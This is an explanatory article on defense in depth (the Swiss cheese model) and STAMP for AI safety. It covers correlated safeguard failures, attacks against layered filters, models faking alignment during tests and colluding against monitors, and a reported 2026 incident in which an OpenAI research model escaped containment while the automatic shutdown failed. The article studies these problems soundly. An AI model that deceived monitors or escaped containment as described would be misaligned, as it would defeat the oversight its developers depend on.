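The Center for AI Safety has also taught the model in its machine learning safety course, to illustrate how several layers of protection can improve safety. *Summary of ML Safety Course* lists it alongside the bow tie model and a method that ranks possible failures by their severity, their probability and how easily people can detect them.

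The idea reached governments through a series of reports by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", and notes that people sometimes call this the Swiss cheese model. It treats independence as a goal for developers, which is more careful than assuming the layers are already independent.

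The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, calls defense in depth helpful for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective. Some layers would lie outside the AI model, such as controls on training data.

The experts warned, however, that defense in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own. They thought it suited accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than complex systemic risks. Leveson objects that simple models miss the systemic causes of accidents, whereas the experts were concerned with harms to society that may involve no accident. For example, if AI systems put many people out of work by doing those people's jobs well, there is no malfunction for another layer to catch.

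The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, is closer to what developers do. It includes a Swiss cheese diagram and explains that developers use multiple safeguards because every technique has limitations. The safeguards include tools that detect harmful outputs or attempts to get around other protections, and watermarks for tracing AI-generated content. Watermarks help people respond to harmful content but do not stop anyone from producing it.

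The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, calls defense in depth "a core principle in risk management". Developers increasingly combine AI models trained to behave safely with filters on user inputs and model outputs, and with other monitors. These slices are much more like Reason's defenses than the research areas of 2021 were, because each can stop a particular request or answer.

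The experts found that developers had made their systems harder to attack, but attackers still succeeded at a high rate. They also saw fundamental limits to protecting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the developer's input filter, output filter and monitoring all at once.

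## Do the objections hold for AI systems?

Leveson's objection that layers may not be independent has more evidence behind it in AI than the other objections do. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors, though mostly on quizzes and programming tasks rather than on safeguards. The evidence about intelligent opponents and failures of whole systems is mainly arguments and individual cases.

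### Which alignment techniques would fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask which methods of making AI systems safe would stop working under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance that a method brings.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
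- Deception: early in their development, systems start pretending to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine the methods that use one system to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

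The table shows which of these apply to each of seven techniques, according to the paper's summary.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model rates the answers by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization |
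| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
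| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and training builds their combined skill into a stronger one | Cost, generalization |

The first three techniques are in use or fit easily into current training, and they share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, so they complement each other much better. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, so it is uncertain whether developers could combine the two.

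Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails alongside existing techniques. If an existing layer fails 10% of the time, adding a second layer that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, would lower the joint failure rate to 5%. A layer that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, would lower it to 2%.

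Dung and Mai base their analysis on reasoning rather than measurement and call it "highly exploratory". They summarize iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, for example, but warn in the text that both could occur. Two techniques that share a failure mode may also fail in different cases. Each might have a modest chance of failing against a deceptive system, and one might catch what the other missed. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and other protections around a model, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work differently from training.

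### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Using only these questions keeps good models from appearing similar merely because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Part of the effect may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models are therefore more likely to choose them.

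In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a related measure that corrects for chance. They found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. A developer who uses one model to monitor another could therefore improve both and still lose some of the benefit of having two. But wrong answers on a quiz are only indirect evidence about whether a monitor would miss an attack or a dangerous action.

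Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains how such overlap affects software security. Let b be the chance that one system, the builder, introduces a flaw in a particular task, and t the chance that a second system, the tester, misses such a flaw. Both chances vary from task to task. If nothing but the difficulty of the task connects the two systems, the average chance that a flaw gets past both is:

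P(escape) = mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the builder tends to make errors on the same tasks on which the tester tends to miss them. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that b and t are both 2% on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones. Each system then fails 10% of the time, so multiplying the averages predicts an undetected flaw in 1% of tasks. The actual figure is 1.64%, because the hard tasks are harder for both systems. This calculation doesn't include an event that makes both systems fail at once, as the earlier one with a shared cause did.

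Ghanem worries that companies increasingly use one family of models to write software, defend it and attack it in tests. A model that treats a flaw as normal code may write it, overlook it in review and never test for it. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, because nobody has directly measured shared failures across all three roles.

Experiments limited to programming do show shared failures. Leveson and John Knight tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem describes two recent experiments that found the same pattern in AI-written code. In the first, five coding agents using 23 models produced 48 programs to the specification Knight and Leveson had used. Many failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification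 was difficult or ambiguous, but taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the second, which covered 224 problems and 12 models, a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced.

Extra layers are therefore worth having even when they share some failures. Buying models from different companies only partly reduces the overlap, because the companies train them on much of the same public text. Ghanem also recommends tools that work on other principles, such as programs that search for inputs that cause a crash, and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. These tools cannot determine whether the specification describes what people need. Human reviewers can judge that, but they lose some independence if they read the AI system's verdict before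 forming their own.

### Can two safeguards cover each other's holes?

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested two safeguards that work in different ways. For the first, they filtered out documents that might teach biology relevant to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a later stage. The second safeguard, circuit breaking, alters a trained model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject.

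The researchers tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Filtering alone withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could. Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, but circuit breaking largely prevented this.

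Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted attacks that give the model example questions with answers, and attacks that interfere with its internal activity, better than either safeguard did alone. Against hostile retraining, adding circuit breaking to filtering helped at best slightly, probably because further training quickly undoes circuit breaking, even when the training material is harmless. That leaves filtering to provide most of the protection. None of the defenses, alone or together, withstood the strongest combined attack the researchers tried.

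Adding another layer does not necessarily help. O'Brien and colleagues tried a third safeguard, training models on false information about the dangerous subject. It brought no clear benefit, and the filtered models often scored higher on the knowledge tests afterward. The researchers suspected that the false documents had helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

These results are good evidence that safeguards can complement each other. They don't show that the two safeguards fail independently, since the combination can outperform either one alone as long as their failures don't overlap completely. The models were also small by current standards, and answering questions about biology is much easier than building a weapon.

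### Opponents who look for the holes

In Reason's model, circumstances such as a staff shortage open holes without anyone looking for them. Someone attacking an AI system looks for holes and can reuse any they find. A safeguard's average failure rate is then less informative, because the attacker will not choose requests at random.

Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. Suppose three layers together let through one harmful request in a thousand. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. But a company that notices repeated attempts can close the account, so layers that expose an attacker are valuable even when they stop only some requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people run copies on their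 own computers.

Weaknesses that several layers share are especially useful to attackers, who therefore have a reason to look for them. Ghanem points out that an input that deceives one model often deceives others with a similar structure, and that malicious training data can affect every model that learns from it.

An AI system could also be the opponent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai cite early evidence that capable models may pretend to have the goals their developers want. If a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, its training would look more reliable than it was. A monitor might also look more reliable than it was, because the model would never have tried to evade it during the test. Someone who multiplied the two measured failure rates would then be multiplying two figures that were too low for the same reason.

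Reason's picture can still represent such a case by showing a hole in every layer. But it cannot show that an attacker is searching for the holes, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often an attack will succeed.

### When every part does its job

Joshua Kroll and three colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that developers focus too much on the AI model and too little on the organizations and people around it. The AUC in the title is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. Kroll and colleagues regard good scores on tests of accuracy, bias or alignment as necessary but not enough to establish that a system is safe in use.

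One of their examples is a program that American health care providers used to choose high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers measured how sick patients were by the cost of their care. But Black patients spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it.

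This resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still caused the harm, and a second program checking its predictions would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone had to question whether the program should be predicting costs at all.

Kroll and colleagues also criticize organizations that multiply small failure rates and ignore the result because it is tiny. They recommend senior safety staff, rewards for employees who raise doubts, and serious reviews of near misses. These proposals draw on disasters such as Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where business pressure had weakened safety work. The cases show that organizations can cause accidents, which Reason also believed. But Kroll and colleagues chose them to illustrate known failings, so the cases cannot show how often such failings cause harm in AI or how well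 the proposed remedies would work.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future systems, because they think risk arises from interactions within real systems. That doesn't follow from their examples, because an AI model could be one part of a larger system and still be the most dangerous part.

Leveson's method, STPA, is a more structured way to look for problems between parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to a scenario from AI control, a field that designs safeguards to work even if the AI system tries to defeat them. The analysis identified several factors that could lead to losses, and the paper suggests that developers' safety claims would be more reliable if they searched for hazards more systematically than they do now. One worked scenario shows that people can use STPA on advanced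 AI, but not that it would prevent more accidents than other methods.

### Two readings of OpenAI's training pause

An incident at OpenAI illustrates how the two approaches differ. On September 20, 2026, an internal research model reached an outside service from a restricted training environment while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

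OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. The two readings that follow are illustrations based on these accounts, not findings of an investigation.

In terms of the Swiss cheese model, two layers failed in the incident, containment and the automatic shutdown. Monitoring worked, and a person eventually stopped the run. The natural remedy is to repair the two failed layers and perhaps add another. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards as defense in depth. They include isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release.

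A control analysis of the incident starts with the safety constraint that a model in a restricted environment must not communicate with the outside, and that the run must stop quickly if it does. The feedback arrived, but the automatic controller did not stop the run, and the human controller stopped it too late. Most of the delay came after the alert, so faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes.

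An analyst using STAMP would then ask what the person who acknowledged the alert believed was happening. That person may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked, or may have lacked the authority or means to stop the run. The published account doesn't make this clear, and each possibility would require a different remedy. Unlike the simple picture, Reason's more detailed drawing would prompt similar questions.

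OpenAI's later changes are consistent with both readings. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the central system goes down, so its failure should not leave models running unchecked. But the 35 seconds begin with the decision rather than the alert, so if people take two hours to decide, the model can keep running for those two hours.

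### Would STAMP work any better?

A skeptic could accept the criticisms of the Swiss cheese model and still doubt that STAMP suits advanced AI. Leveson developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, where engineers can impose limits on a process that has no plans of its own. A highly capable AI system might get around those limits by giving its controllers false information, interfering with their tools or persuading them to relax the rules.

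STAMP's hierarchy of controllers is also hard to apply to large neural networks. Analysts can fit a company or a regulator into the hierarchy, but researchers cannot yet divide a network into levels that they understand and can control separately. STAMP may therefore be more useful for organizing the people and tools around a model than for giving the model safe goals.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence. But the company calls that an aspiration and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because complex new behavior can appear at each level of capability.

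The doubt about constraints is serious, but it gives no reason to prefer the Swiss cheese model. An AI system able to escape a constraint might also get past a filter or a monitor, since both are attempts to impose constraints. An analyst using STAMP at least looks at whether the controllers' information is true and whether their orders take effect. STAMP also covers decisions that don't depend on the AI system's cooperation, such as how much a company spends on safety and whether it starts the next training run.
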